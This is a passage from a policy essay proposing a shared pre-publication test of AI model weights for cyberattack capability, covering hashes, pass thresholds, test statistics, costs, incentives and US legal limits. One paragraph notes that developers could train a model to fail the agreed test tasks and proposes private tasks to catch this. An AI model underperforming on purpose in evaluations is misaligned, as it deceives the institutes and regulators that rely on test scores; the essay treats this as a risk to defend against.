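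Comparing model weights to nuclear material is also misleading. An inspector can discover that uranium is missing by measuring a country's stock, but copying a file leaves the original in place. And if a member breaks a nuclear agreement, the others usually have time to respond before it has a weapon. Publishing dangerous weights does all the damage at once, and later sanctions can't reverse it, so a treaty could deter the first breach but would be of little use afterward.

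### A shared test before publishing weights

A narrower agreement could cover only publishing the weights of models above an agreed danger level. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods appears to be the closest the two governments have come to such an agreement.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would give them to its own country's testing institute. The institute would remove the model's refusals and test it on tasks that all signatories had agreed on. If the model stayed below the danger level, the institute would announce the score and the file's hash, and the developer could publish. If the model reached the level, the developer could still sell access through an API but would keep the weights private. Any other signatory could later download a published model, check that the hash matched and repeat the test.

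Nobody would have to declare training compute or admit a foreign inspector. The institutes would be testing the same files, so if one passed models too leniently, the others would soon find out. They could then stop accepting its results and tell their own hosts and cloud companies not to offer the models it had approved. Hosts could apply the same rule to models from countries outside the agreement, although copies would still circulate elsewhere.

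Cyberattacks are the obvious place to start. The danger level would have to be above what publicly available models can already do, because GLM-5.3's skill at browser exploits cannot be withdrawn. Signatories might set it at completing a simulated network attack like The Last Ones in more than half of attempts, compared with Kimi K3's one in ten.

Running more attempts makes a test less likely to clear a model wrongly. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would complete five or fewer out of ten attempts, and so be wrongly cleared, in about 37% of tests. With 100 attempts and a limit of 50 successes, that figure falls to about 3%. AISI paid about $85 per attempt with Claude Opus, so 100 attempts would cost about $8,500, which is very little compared with the cost of training the model.

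Such a deal would cost less than full strict rules but would also prevent less harm. Suppose it costs each region 1 instead of 3, and prevents 6 of the 10 units of harm because it leaves out dangers that arise inside the developer. A region should then join if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-six chance of complying, down from 30%. But a region would break the deal if being the only lax one gained it more than 5, down from 7. That gain would probably be smaller too, since developers under the deal could still publish all their weaker models and sell the strong ones.

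The signatories would need to include at least the United States, China and France, where Mistral is based. They would have to build the test from tasks that no intelligence service would mind revealing, such as attacks on flaws that everyone has already fixed. Developers could train a model to fail those tasks, so each institute should also keep some tasks private and compare the model's results on them with its public score. A biology test would be much harder to build because the questions could reveal dangerous information. An agreement that covered only cyberattacks would be incomplete, but delaying it until countries also agreed on biology could leave both uncovered.

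The largest difficulty may be that the White House has no general power to stop an American company from publishing weights, and its testing programme expressly leaves open models alone after release. China, by contrast, could refuse one of its proposed export licences to a model that failed the test, and the Commission can act against a model with systemic risk. A law giving the White House power to block publication would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Unless Congress passes such a law and it survives in court, the United States would be asking China to accept a limit that the United States could not guarantee at home.
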